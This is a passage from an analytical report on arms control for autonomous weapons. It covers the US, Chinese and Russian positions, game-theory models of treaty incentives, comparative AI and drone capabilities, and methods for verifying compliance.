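Trump's stated aim in the memorandum, "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", is harder to reconcile with mutual limits. He also accuses competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight. The Pentagon is reorganising itself to use drones in large numbers. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it should reach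 initial capability by 1 October 2027. Its mission is to build cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and at scale. Many of these will probably have remote pilots, so the command isn't proof of a plan for mass autonomous attack, but it will give a four-star headquarters an interest in keeping that option.

### China's five features

China has supported a treaty for longer than most people in Washington tend to assume. China's *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016) backed a legally binding protocol on autonomous weapons. In 2018 its diplomats called for a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on their development. They also set out what they meant by such weapons, and China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) applies nearly the same description to "unacceptable" ones. The paper lists five features:

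1. Lethality: the weapon carries enough explosive, or has other means, to kill.
2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or has control "during the entire process of executing a task".
3. Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
4. Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims whatever the conditions, scenario or target.
5. Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

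China's definition is hard to apply to the Israeli Harpy, a loitering drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Since the early 1990s the Harpy has been able to detect and destroy enemy radars by itself, and China bought some in that decade. It carries a warhead, so it is lethal. Whether it is autonomous under that definition depends on when its task begins. Nobody steers a Harpy in flight, but people plan the mission and launch it. If the "entire process" includes the planning, almost no weapon could qualify.

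Even if the task begins at launch, China's definition would not make the original Harpy unacceptable. The Harpy may also meet the condition on termination, since it is usually described as a weapon that its crew cannot call back. But it attacks only radars and does not learn in flight, so it lacks two of the five features.

Russia's V2U, a newer drone, would not be covered either. It appeared in February 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence says it can use AI to find, select and attack targets without an operator, even when jamming blocks radio control. Its software may mistake a bus for a military truck, but that is different from attacking regardless of the target. Nothing public suggests that it teaches itself new abilities during a mission. The drones in the Bakhmut account would not be covered, for the same reasons. It is hard to name an existing weapon with all five features, or to see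 why a general would want one. Humanitarian law already prohibits indiscriminate weapons.

This result assumes that a weapon must have every feature on the list. Most commentators read the paper that way, but the paper does not state it. In the unofficial English translation from China (2022), the words "include but not limited to" come before the list. Those words narrow the definition further if the listed features are requirements, since there could be more of them, but broaden it if the features are examples of what makes a weapon unacceptable. One feature alone can't be enough in every case, because lethality alone would outlaw rifles. Lethality and autonomy together would outlaw the V2U, and the Harpy too if its task begins at launch. Negotiators could learn a good deal by asking Chinese diplomats which combinations they have in mind.

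On a charitable reading, China wants governments to agree first on the worst weapons and to regulate the others. In a December 2021 position paper, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked for human control of weapons and for "efforts" to ensure that people can suspend them. China's 2022 paper similarly describes acceptable weapons as ones that remain under human control and that people can suspend at any time. A drone that flies beyond radio contact would not meet that description. A treaty that made the description binding would therefore restrict far more than a ban on the weapons China calls unacceptable, and it would affect weapons that armies actually use.

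Sceptics think the definition lets Beijing support a ban without restricting its own forces. An article on the legal site Lawfare called the 2018 version very narrow, "with many exclusions". China's conditions support this reading. In its 2022 paper, China asked for a balance between humanitarian concerns and the development of national defence. In October 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", but gave no date. A month later, China's *Working paper* (2025) praised the CCW, where China can block any text, as irreplaceable in dealing with indiscriminate conventional weapons.

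The sceptical reading explains the record better. If China had wanted to begin with the worst weapons, it could have stopped at those that nobody can control or stop, without requiring that they also evolve. Still, China has put in writing a standard that humans be able to suspend a weapon, and other governments can test its sincerity by proposing to make that standard law.

### Russia, India and Israel

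Russia rejects new law more openly than China does. In 2022 it submitted a working paper on how international law applies to autonomous weapons, which UNIDIR's *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023) compares with other proposals. Russia holds that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons and needs no adapting. It accepts that humans should keep control but wants each state to decide how. Like the United States, it argues that autonomous weapons may make fewer mistakes than human operators. It also insists that any discussion weigh humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence interests.

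Russia has also tried to slow the talks. According to SIPRI, the Geneva experts met for seven days in 2019 instead of ten because Russia insisted. Alexander Kmentt, who heads the Austrian foreign ministry's disarmament department, accuses Russia in *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) of using procedure to cause delay and of rejecting any expression of urgency in the group's reports. Austria leads the campaign for a treaty, so he is not neutral, but SIPRI's account of the shortened session supports him. The war in Ukraine also shows why Russia would oppose limits. Both sides jam radio links heavily, and if the Ukrainian investigators are right about the Molniya, Russia already has a weapon that a serious treaty would restrict.

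India considers a binding instrument premature and wants the discussion to stay in the CCW. Israel says existing law is sufficient and stresses that autonomy might bring military and humanitarian advantages. Israel makes and exports loitering drones, and India has bought them, so both have a direct interest in the outcome.

### Where the positions meet and conflict

All five governments accept that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. They and the other CCW parties agreed on both points in 2019. All five have also defended the CCW as the proper place for the talks. The usual argument is that rules are useless unless the main military powers join. Kmentt replies, persuasively, that a government that waits for everyone must meanwhile accept weapons it believes break the law, whether in its own forces or an enemy's. He also doubts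 that a weapon beyond human control offers much military advantage. That is less persuasive for drones in heavy jamming, because autonomy lets them keep operating when they lose contact with the operator.

Washington and Beijing disagree about whether a treaty is desirable, but their positions differ less in practice than they appear to. The Pentagon defines autonomous weapons broadly and prohibits none of them. China would prohibit some, but its definition is so narrow that it could keep every weapon it is known to have. Either government could field a Harpy, for example, under its own approach.

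China's position that people must be able to suspend a weapon would conflict with American policy if other countries took it literally. A rule that people must be able to stop a weapon at any time would exclude many drones built to keep attacking after they lose contact. The Pentagon's directive does not clearly exclude them. It requires procedures for switching a weapon off, but it also allows weapons that no operator supervises, provided that they stay within the time and area their commander set. American negotiators would probably offer those limits instead of a radio link. China would then have to decide whether it had meant the stricter standard, which would restrict its own forces too.

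## Why the side that is ahead has little reason to sign

Diplomats rarely argue in public that a treaty would make their country lose its lead, but analysts outside government do. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the fullest recent case in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They oppose any AI treaty with China, military or otherwise, and want the United States to prevent China from obtaining the technology instead.

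Michaela Dodge is a research scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, which published the article in its own journal in July. The institute has doubted arms control for decades. Colin Gray, one of its founders, wrote a book subtitled *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, which the article draws on. Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies and is now a visiting scholar at Cambridge University's Centre for Geopolitics. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the middle section, on the current state of AI, and that they edited it. The article argues for one side and gives little room to the other, but its reasoning is clear enough to test.

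### Denying China the technology

Dodge and Hochberg begin by calling arms control for AI a category error. Arms control counts weapons and caps their number, whereas AI is a "general-purpose enabling capability". The same model can write a legal brief and help with a phishing campaign, and an inspector would find nothing to count. They argue that countries really compete over computing power, chip factories, engineers and electricity.

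Dodge and Hochberg think China wants a treaty because it is behind in both foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which companies build other AI products) and the hardware that runs them. A rule that slowed every country would narrow the gap even if China obeyed it, and they expect China to cheat. They interpret Beijing's 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization as a way for a "fast-follower" to delay the leader while gaining access to its technology.

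They think legal differences between the two countries would make the imbalance worse. The American legal system would enforce a treaty, so American companies and officials would mostly obey it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies and officials did not. As evidence, they cite China's record on trade agreements and German and Soviet violations of earlier arms treaties.

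Dodge and Hochberg would instead have Washington act without Chinese consent. The United States and its allies control most of the supply of advanced chips and of the tools that make them. Dodge and Hochberg would deny China both, along with software, skilled people and access to foreign data centres. They cite estimates that this advantage has a half-life of five to ten years, and they think good policy could make it ten.

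The category error is a good objection to a treaty that caps AI in general, but a weaker one to a treaty on autonomous weapons, which would limit one use of the technology. Chemistry is general-purpose too, yet nearly all countries have agreed to ban chemical weapons. An inspector may be unable to tell whether a drone's software picks its own targets, but this makes the limit hard to check and does not show that there is nothing to limit.

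China's conduct in Geneva also fits their theory badly. A government that hoped to slow the United States with a treaty on autonomous weapons would define them broadly, to cover as many American weapons as possible. China's definition is very narrow, which looks more like an attempt to protect its own options. The theory may fit Beijing's wider proposals on AI governance better.

Their argument about the law is stronger. To hide a forbidden weapon, the Pentagon would have to keep the secret from Congress, the press and its own suppliers, and the dispute with Anthropic showed how publicly a supplier can object. A Chinese company would risk much more by objecting publicly. But an American president can withdraw from a treaty openly, so the law would constrain Washington less than they suggest.

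Export controls, the alternative Dodge and Hochberg prefer to a treaty, are the weakest part of their argument. They describe how often restricted chips get past the controls. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over the destination of servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review of Chinese tender documents found at least 11 organisations seeking to use restricted chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg take these failures as proof that nobody could enforce an AI treaty, yet their own policy depends on preventing them. They could fairly reply that imperfect export controls still slow China somewhat, while a treaty that one side breaks slows only the side that complies. But the United States could keep its chip controls and also sign a treaty on autonomous weapons, if China were willing to sign on those terms.

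### Suspicion in Beijing

China might well suspect that an American proposal for mutual limits was meant to freeze the competition while the United States was ahead. In a collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's security institute, complains that Washington increasingly treats export controls, investment restrictions and technology alliances as matters of national security. Xiao asks Americans not to view all of AI governance through "technological containment". Someone who sees American policy that way could easily suspect such a motive, though Xiao does not allege it. A Chinese official who read Dodge and Hochberg's advice to deny China capability "as broadly as possible" would have good reason to suspect it.

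Each suspicion could be justified for a different rule. A cap on the computing power used for military AI would mostly hold back the United States, which has more of it. China has very little data from real combat, so it would be more constrained by a rule that autonomous weapons must first be validated against such data. Either government could propose the rule that suited it and accurately say that it applied equally to both.

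In the same collection, Qi Haotian of Peking University is pessimistic about either side holding back first, and writes that "neither side is willing, or likely, to appear weak" in military AI. In the usual account of an arms race, two countries that only want to be safe build up arms because neither can be sure of the other. Qi thinks the present case is worse because both governments also hope the technology will shift the balance in their favour. If so, reassurance would not be enough, because each would still want the advantage even if it no longer feared the other.

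### The logic in numbers

Ruben Brekelmans called the problem a "prisoner's dilemma" when he was Dutch defence minister, according to Hayadan's *Fear of aiding the enemy is hindering international agreements*. The term comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide. In the table, each country either restrains itself or builds autonomous weapons without limits. The invented scores show how well each country does, with the American score first in every pair.

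| | China restrains | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China restrains itself, the United States gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by building. If China builds, the United States gets 1 by restraining itself and 2 by building. Building is better in both cases, and the same is true for China. So both build and get 2 each, although both would get 3 if they both restrained themselves. A promise does not help, because each does better by breaking it whether or not the other keeps it.

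Both governments' behavior is largely consistent with the table. Trump has ordered faster adoption of military AI, and in late July Xi Jinping told a Politburo session that the Chinese military should "strengthen the military application of unmanned intelligent technologies", as Varma (2026) reports in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*.

But the result depends on the scores, and the 4 for building alone may be too high. Qi describes how a lead could endanger the country that has it. If better reconnaissance and faster strikes let one side threaten the other's nuclear forces, the weaker side might fire them early for fear of losing them. Accidents could also start a war that the stronger side did not want. Suppose these dangers cut the value of building alone from 4 to 2.5. A country then does better by restraining itself if it is sure the other will too, since 3 is more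 than 2.5. If the other builds, the country still does better by building.

The choice then depends on how much each side trusts the other. If p is the probability that the other side restrains itself, restraint is worth 3p + 1(1 − p) on average, or 1 + 2p, and building is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 0.5p. Restraint is therefore better only when p is above two thirds. A government that puts p at 50% should build, because restraint is worth 2 to it and building 2.25. At 80% it should hold back, because restraint is worth 2.6 and building 2.4. A treaty with good inspection could raise each side's confidence above the two-thirds threshold.

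Two automated forces facing each other could also set off an accident, so it is a little odd to count these dangers only when one country builds alone. If that risk lowers the score for mutual building from 2 to 1.5, the confidence needed for a treaty to be worthwhile falls from two thirds to one half. The figures are illustrative, but the comparison shows why people who fear accidental war tend to be more hopeful about a treaty.

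Better inspection does not help if one side expects to win the race. Suppose the United States is ahead, so that an open race would give it 3.5 and China 1.5, while mutual restraint would give each of them 3. With perfect inspection, neither side could cheat, so the only choice left would be between mutual restraint and the open race. The United States would choose the race because it gains more that way, not because it fears that China would cheat. This is the core of the second premise, which would therefore hold even if verification were completely solved.

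China could still win American consent with a concession, because in this example the treaty produces 6 points in total and the race only 5. If the concession transferred 1 point from China to the United States, the United States would end up with 4 and China with 2, and both would do better than in the race. Any transfer between 0.5 and 1.5 points would work.

That bargain assumes that each government cares only about how well it does itself. Rivals who may one day fight also care about the gap between them, which scholars of international relations call the problem of relative gains. The United States is 2 points ahead in the race and would still be 2 points ahead after the concession. If both governments cared only about the gap, the United States would gain nothing from the deal and would be worse off with a smaller concession, while China would refuse a larger one. Governments that care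 about both their own results and the gap have some room for a deal. If each counts a point gained by the other as half a point lost, the concession has to be worth between about 0.8 and 1.2 points.

The more Washington and Beijing expect to fight over Taiwan, the more the gap between them matters, and the harder it is to find a concession that satisfies both. No sensible government cares only about the gap, since it would then count a war that ruined both countries equally as no loss.

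### Who is ahead in what

The argument needs a leader, and in 2026 no single country leads in everything that matters for these weapons.

American companies still have the best AI models, but their lead is shrinking. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By then, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu had reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, in which AI carries out programming tasks with little supervision. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, put the gap at about 3%. The two figures may rest on different methods, and both compare general performance, so they are weak evidence about which country has better software for military tasks such as finding a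 tank under trees.

China may also care less about having the best model than Americans assume. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says Chinese developers have different priorities partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of government policy. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, another contributor to the Tsinghua collection, says the American approach centres on models, while the Chinese one aims to spread AI through industry and public services. The Chinese approach might better prepare a military that wants competent software in a very large number of cheap machines.

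The American side has a clearer lead in chips. American companies design the leading AI processors, factories in Taiwan make most of them, and allied countries supply much of the equipment. This lead helps with training large models and searching masses of intelligence data, so it matters for decision-support systems and for strikes on leaders. It matters much less for a drone that recognises vehicles. Russia could get the cheap Nvidia computers in its Molniya drones despite years of sanctions, so export controls are unlikely to keep such parts from China.

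China leads drone production by a wide margin. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, expects Chinese manufacturers to produce 8 to 15 million this year. In December 2025 the Pentagon set a target of 300,000 military drones by 2027, and even the lower Chinese figure is more than 25 times that. The comparison overstates the military gap, because the Chinese total surely includes many civilian aircraft. But a country with those factories, motors and batteries could switch to making weapons much faster than one without them.

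Charles Ferguson, a technology investor with shares in Nvidia and stakes in many AI start-ups, also says China has the world's best software for controlling drone swarms, and mentions displays of more than 30,000 drones. Drones in a light show usually follow routes planned in advance, and nobody is jamming them or shooting at them, so these displays are better evidence of manufacturing and coordination than of readiness for war.

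China's advantage in production goes beyond drones. A Washington consultancy has found that China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States does, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. China has more than 400 naval ships, a third more than the American fleet has.

The United States has the advantage in experience. China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, and did rather poorly. Its air force last shot down a crewed aircraft in 1967, according to *China’s military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons* (Ma, 2026). Chinese training is often scripted, and some training records are false. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), which relies partly on interviews with foreign officers who had dealt with Chinese forces, concludes that China could have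 serious trouble with dynamic targeting, which means quickly finding and attacking unplanned targets. It adds that commanders share authority with political commissars, and that recent purges have removed many of the officers who would run a war.

These weaknesses affect AI directly, because software that recognises targets needs examples to learn from. Ferguson considers China "severely deficient" in combat data, though he thinks it probably gets some from Russia, Iran and hacking. The weaknesses may also make China more interested in autonomous weapons, because a force that struggles with unplanned targets has more to gain from machines that find them. Machines also do not need the initiative that Chinese training seems to discourage. But a party that puts a commissar beside every commander may not want weapons that operate without human supervision.

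China is trying to learn from other countries' wars, which can at best make up for part of its own lack of combat experience. *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026) traces how Chinese analysts identify innovations in Ukraine and how the military turns them into training, purchases and new equipment. *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (Institute for the Study of War, 2026), however, argues that long investment in AI-controlled swarms and large reconnaissance drones probably distorts what the Chinese military sees. Both could be right, since an army can copy a drone quickly and still misunderstand why it worked.

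The American lead in experience has limits too. American forces have recently fought insurgents and weaker states such as Iraq and Iran, not a major power. They also have trouble adopting what American companies invent, so having the world's best AI companies does not guarantee that AI gets into weapons quickly. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) identifies eight bottlenecks, with autonomous drones as its main example.

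It is therefore hard to tell which country would lose more from a ban on autonomous weapons. The United States would lose the chance to use better software and combat data against a larger force. China would lose much of the benefit of its factories, because a drone without autonomy needs an operator, and building a million drones would be far easier than training pilots for all of them. The second premise assumes that both governments know who is ahead. For autonomous weapons they may not, so the premise is weaker than Dodge and Hochberg's picture of a single AI race suggests. It could still count against a treaty, because each government knows its own plans better than its rival's and may well decide that it is giving up more.

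### A trade between different leads

Each country leads in some area, so each has something to offer. In the numerical example, China had to find a concession valuable enough to the United States, and a lead in another kind of weapon could give China one.

One possible treaty could exchange Chinese limits on aerial drone swarms for American limits on underwater drones. China's factories give it an advantage in large aerial swarms, which could help it attack Taiwan. Jones and colleagues call submarine and anti-submarine warfare the Chinese navy's "Achilles' heel", and they urge Washington to speed up production of cheap underwater drones that could lay mines and carry out strikes. Those drones could help sink an invasion fleet. Both countries would therefore be giving up something they valued in a war over Taiwan.

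The exchange would be hard to balance. Radio barely travels through seawater, so an underwater drone that must wait for orders is much less useful, while an aerial drone can often keep a link to its pilot. Equal limits on autonomy would therefore weaken the Americans more, and they would ask for a larger Chinese concession in return. A military preparing to defend Taiwan would also be very reluctant to give up a weapon that exploits a known Chinese weakness.

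Others have suggested that the United States relax its export controls in return for an AI safety treaty. Ferguson calls such proposals unwise and unlikely to succeed. Even if both sides accepted the terms, Beijing could abandon its promise a year later, when Washington could no longer take back the chips it had delivered. Renting China computing time in foreign data centres would suit a bargain better, because the supplier could cut off access. But it would leave China dependent on American goodwill, which it has been trying to escape.

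Third countries complicate any deal. An American lead over China is also a lead over Russia, and a treaty with Beijing alone would give up part of the lead over Russia without getting anything from Moscow in return. China would have the same worry about India. Ferguson raises this problem for the race to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and it is at least as serious for drones, which many more countries can make. Ukraine alone expects to produce ten million this year.

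### Short leads, copying and accidental war

Critics of the argument reply that a lead is worth little if it soon disappears. Suppose each country receives its score above every year for ten years. If both restrain themselves throughout, each gets 30 points. A country that breaks the treaty at the start gets 4 points a year until its rival catches up, and 2 a year after that. Its total is 20 points plus 2 for every year the lead lasts, so it gets more than 30 points only if the lead lasts more than five years.

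Analysts usually estimate the American lead in AI models at a few months, which by this reckoning would be too short to justify breaking a treaty. The lead in chips might be long enough, if it really has a half-life of five to ten years. But this reckoning gives every year equal weight. A government that planned to seize or defend Taiwan in a particular year would need to be ahead only then, and could consider a lead of a few months well worth having.

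A shrinking lead also gives the leader a reason to bargain sooner. If the gap in models really fell from more than 10% to about 3% in little over a year, the United States has more to offer now than it will have later. Dodge and Hochberg's estimate for chips implies the same. They want to use the remaining years to develop the technology faster, but a leader who expects to be caught could equally use them to negotiate favourable terms. Neither government can be sure who will be ahead in 2035, which should make equal rules look fairer to both. In practice this works badly, because each can also believe it will win.

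Copying is one reason the gaps close. Baptista (2026) reports in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that Chinese researchers have used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence. Dodge and Hochberg think the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained its R1 model on the output of Western models. They also cite Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding tool to carry out 80% to 90% of a spying campaign against about thirty targets.

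They offer these cases as reasons to distrust China, but the cases also weaken their claim that a pause would let China race ahead. A country that learns from American models will learn more slowly if there are no new ones to copy. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish the capability China builds with its own chips, engineers and data from the capability it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's output). They argue that the important figure is what the gap would become if American companies slowed down. That depends on the size of each share, and the leader risks less by slowing if the American share is larger.

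Their argument is about developing the most advanced models, and it is weaker for weapons. China doesn't need a new American model to make millions of drones, and it can study the war in Ukraine whatever American companies do. A pause in American work on autonomous weapons would therefore slow China less than a pause in work on the most advanced models.

Accidental war is a better reason for the leader to sign, because it would harm the leader as well. In the scenario Qi describes, AI shortens the time for decisions, commanders trust recommendations they cannot examine, and a local incident grows before anyone in either capital understands it. The two countries could, in Qi's phrase, "win the race but lose security". If the danger is large enough, even a country well ahead would prefer mutual restraint to an open race. In the earlier example, the United States would change its mind once accidents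 took more than half a point off its 3.5.

Nobody knows whether the danger is that large. No malfunctioning autonomous weapon has yet started a war, and governments tend to trust their own machines more than their rivals'. Qi concedes that recognising a common risk is not enough to stop the cycle of suspicion. Ferguson, who sees almost no hope for strategic arms control, still thinks the two countries may cooperate to keep AI from starting a war by accident. They can do that without giving up any weapons. Qi suggests a channel through which each side could quickly find out whether a dangerous anomaly was "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading". Such a channel would be well worth having, but if it worked, it would also make an arms race safer, and the side that is ahead would have one less reason to accept limits on the weapons themselves.

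## Why compliance would be hard to check

Even if Washington and Beijing agreed on terms, each would want to know whether the other was keeping them. The third premise is that neither could find out without exposing military secrets. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up, called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", though it urged the government to look for ways to verify it. Dodge and Hochberg consider meaningful verification almost impossible against a hostile government. But an army has to build, store and fire its weapons, which leaves evidence.

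### What an inspector would have to establish

Suppose a Chinese inspector visits an American base and examines an armed drone with a camera, a radio and an onboard computer. If the treaty allows remotely piloted drones and bans autonomous ones, the inspector has to establish that this drone cannot choose and attack a target by itself, and that it still won't be able to next month. The inspector can't establish either by looking at it, because a remotely piloted drone needs the same parts. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) says that making such a weapon fully autonomous could be as simple as "throwing a (software) switch".

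Outward signs would help a little. An inspector who found a warehouse full of armed drones without antennas, like the Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia, would have good reason to ask whether they operate without human control. But a government that wanted to cheat could fit a cheap antenna to each one.

An inspector who read the software could check whether the program waits for an operator's command before it attacks, but would find it harder to predict what a trained neural network will recognise as a target. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can repeat, while no method of examining neural networks yet produces evidence that AI experts would generally accept. This is a serious problem for a rule that lets autonomous weapons attack tanks but not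 people. It is less serious for a ban on autonomy itself, because the inspector would be checking whether the software requires human approval.

Neither military is likely to show its rival this software, and even a full inspection would soon be out of date. The physicist Jürgen Altmann notes in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that the owner could load a different version as soon as the inspectors left. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington research institute CNAS, adds that a government can update software far faster than it can build missiles, and that the update can reach far more weapons.

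Inspectors could check a random sample of drones, so the large number of them is a smaller problem than it seems. If 1% of a country's drones carried forbidden software, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). But sampling can't reveal software that the country plans to install on the first day of a war.

### Why inspection threatens the inspected

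In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the main obstacle to arms control is a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors need enough access to make cheating too risky, but the same access can let them learn where a base is vulnerable or what other weapons it holds. If deterring cheating requires more access than the inspected country can safely allow, no agreement will work.

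In their formal model, if inspection reveals nothing else of military use, the two sides can always make a deal, however tempting it is to cheat, because each can let the other look. Fear of cheating therefore cannot explain the failure of arms control by itself, and inspection must also be dangerous for the side that allows it.

Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq in the 1990s. To confirm that Saddam Hussein had given up his weapons of mass destruction, inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes. That office also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Saddam obstructed the inspectors, and Washington took this as evidence of weapons that Iraq no longer had. Coe and Vaynman conclude that full inspection would have prevented the 2003 war. It is debatable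 whether disarmament alone would have satisfied Washington, but the case shows that a government with no forbidden weapons can still have a strong reason to keep inspectors out.

Good design can reduce the danger. In the 1980s American negotiators proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime anywhere", then realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories on those terms. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed narrower access. At one missile factory, a sensor at the exit showed whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the technical details of the others. Fujimoto and Benz describe another device used under the treaty. It measured neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, but nobody has an equivalent instrument for a drone's software.

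How dangerous inspection seems also depends on who is judging it. Soviet leaders eventually decided that their generals were resisting inspection mostly to hide waste and incompetence. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval at home, such as a change of leader, can make agreements between adversaries possible, including some with intensive verification. A treaty that seems unacceptable in Beijing or Washington today might therefore seem acceptable under another government, though nobody can plan on that.

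The trade-off is likely to be severe for drones. Coe and Vaynman expect it to be worst for weapons that are small, quick to produce and similar to civilian goods, especially if a government keeps them near other secrets. Between the world wars, the great powers failed to limit their air forces partly because a factory that made commercial aircraft could switch to bombers. China's drone factories pose the same problem. Britain also opposed inspection then because it would have exposed what the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". A Chinese commander whose training records are falsified has a similar reason to keep foreigners away from his exercises.

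### How much inspection a treaty would need

The scores from the earlier example show how the trade-off can prevent a treaty. Each country gets 3 if both restrain themselves, 4 if it builds alone and 2 if both build. Suppose inspectors catch a cheater with probability d, and the only penalty is that the other country starts building too. The cheater gets 4 if it escapes detection and 2 if it does not, so cheating is worth on average:

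4(1 − d) + 2d = 4 − 2d

Keeping the treaty is worth 3 to a country, and cheating is worth 4 − 2d, where d is the chance that inspectors catch a cheater. Keeping the treaty is therefore the better choice only if that chance is above 50%.

Next, let i stand for the intrusiveness of inspection, from 0 for no access to 1 for complete access, and assume that detection rises exactly in step with it, so that d = i. Each unit of intrusiveness costs the inspected country an amount c in lost secrets. The country pays this whether it cheats or not, so the detection threshold stays at 0.5. But the treaty is now worth only 3 − ci, and the country will accept it only if that is at least the 2 it would get from an arms race. At the threshold:

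3 − 0.5c ≥ 2, so c ≤ 2

If c is above 2, no level of inspection works, because giving inspectors enough access to catch enough cheaters would harm the inspected country more than the treaty would benefit it.

The conditions are much stricter for a country that is ahead. Suppose it would get 2.75 from the race. Getting caught then costs it less, because the race it returns to is one it is winning. Cheating is worth 4(1 − d) + 2.75d, or 4 − 1.25d, and this falls below 3 only when d exceeds 0.8. The leader must therefore accept an intrusiveness of at least 0.8, and it gains only 0.25 from the treaty to pay for it:

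3 − 0.8c ≥ 2.75, so c ≤ 0.3125, or about 0.31

The same steps give the figures for a country that is behind.

| Inspected country's score in a race | Detection needed | Highest acceptable cost per unit of intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (behind) | 40% | 3.75 |
| 2 (level) | 50% | 2 |
| 2.75 (ahead) | 80% | 0.31 |

The leader needs twice as much inspection as the country behind it, but can tolerate less than a tenth of the burden per unit of inspection. If both accept the same procedures, as rivals usually insist, those procedures must be intrusive enough to meet the leader's requirements. A leader that expected a payoff of 3.5 from the race, as in the earlier example, would refuse to sign even if inspection imposed no burden.

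These numbers only illustrate the mechanism. Nobody knows the real scores, and detection need not rise in step with intrusiveness. The INF factory sensor was valuable because it detected a lot while revealing few secrets. If a similar device gave 80% detection at an intrusiveness of 0.2, the leader could accept a loss of 1.25 per unit of intrusiveness instead of 0.31. A verification method is therefore most valuable if it catches many violations for each secret it exposes.

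### Records of human authorisation

Gubrud and Altmann's answer is to check attacks after they have happened instead of weapons in storage. Their treaty would require an accountable person to authorise every attack by a remotely operated weapon, and the military would have to keep proof. As Altmann describes the method, it has five steps:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, and the identities of the operator and commander. The weapon records when it fired.
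2. A computer calculates a hash of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single bit of the original. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. Devices at the control station and on the weapon store the hashes with the time. Altmann calls them "glass boxes", because their design would be public. The station also sends its code to the weapon, to show that the two were in contact.
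4. An international organisation collects the hashes during inspections or over a secure link. The military keeps the records themselves.
5. Months later, the organisation selects some attacks, at random or because it is suspicious, and asks for the original records. If a record no longer produces the stored hash, someone has changed it.

This method could expose altered records and attacks with no human command behind them. Altmann suggests investigating reactions that seem too fast for a person, and swarms that split into more groups than the available operators could control. The records would also show how long an operator looked at a target before approving it. The method could therefore also help check the use of decision-support systems, where the worry is that people approve a machine's recommendations in seconds, but the treaty would still have to set a minimum review time.

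The method exposes few secrets, but it has large gaps. A hash proves that nobody changed a record afterwards, but a dishonest military could have staged the record. A weapon without a glass box leaves no record, so the organisation would have to learn about its attacks from wreckage or witnesses. Jamming can also leave records incomplete, because the station's code has to reach the weapon straight after the command, and a drone that destroys itself in the attack would have to send its data back beforehand. Autonomy is most useful where jamming is heavy, and there an honest army might produce many incomplete records that looked much like a cheater's.

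No government appears to have tried the method. Altmann expects it to be cheap, because militaries already record remote attacks and the hashing software is in wide use. He also says the glass boxes still need development and testing, and that researchers need to study systematically how a government might cheat.

### Limits on visible features

A treaty could instead limit features that inspectors can see and governments cannot easily change. CNAS suggests size, weight, endurance and payload. Governments worried about swarms of small drones that attack people could ban all small armed drones, autonomous or not, so inspectors would not need to read software. A limit on range could keep autonomous weapons from reaching far behind the front, and a limit on swarm size could reduce the harm from one mistaken launch.

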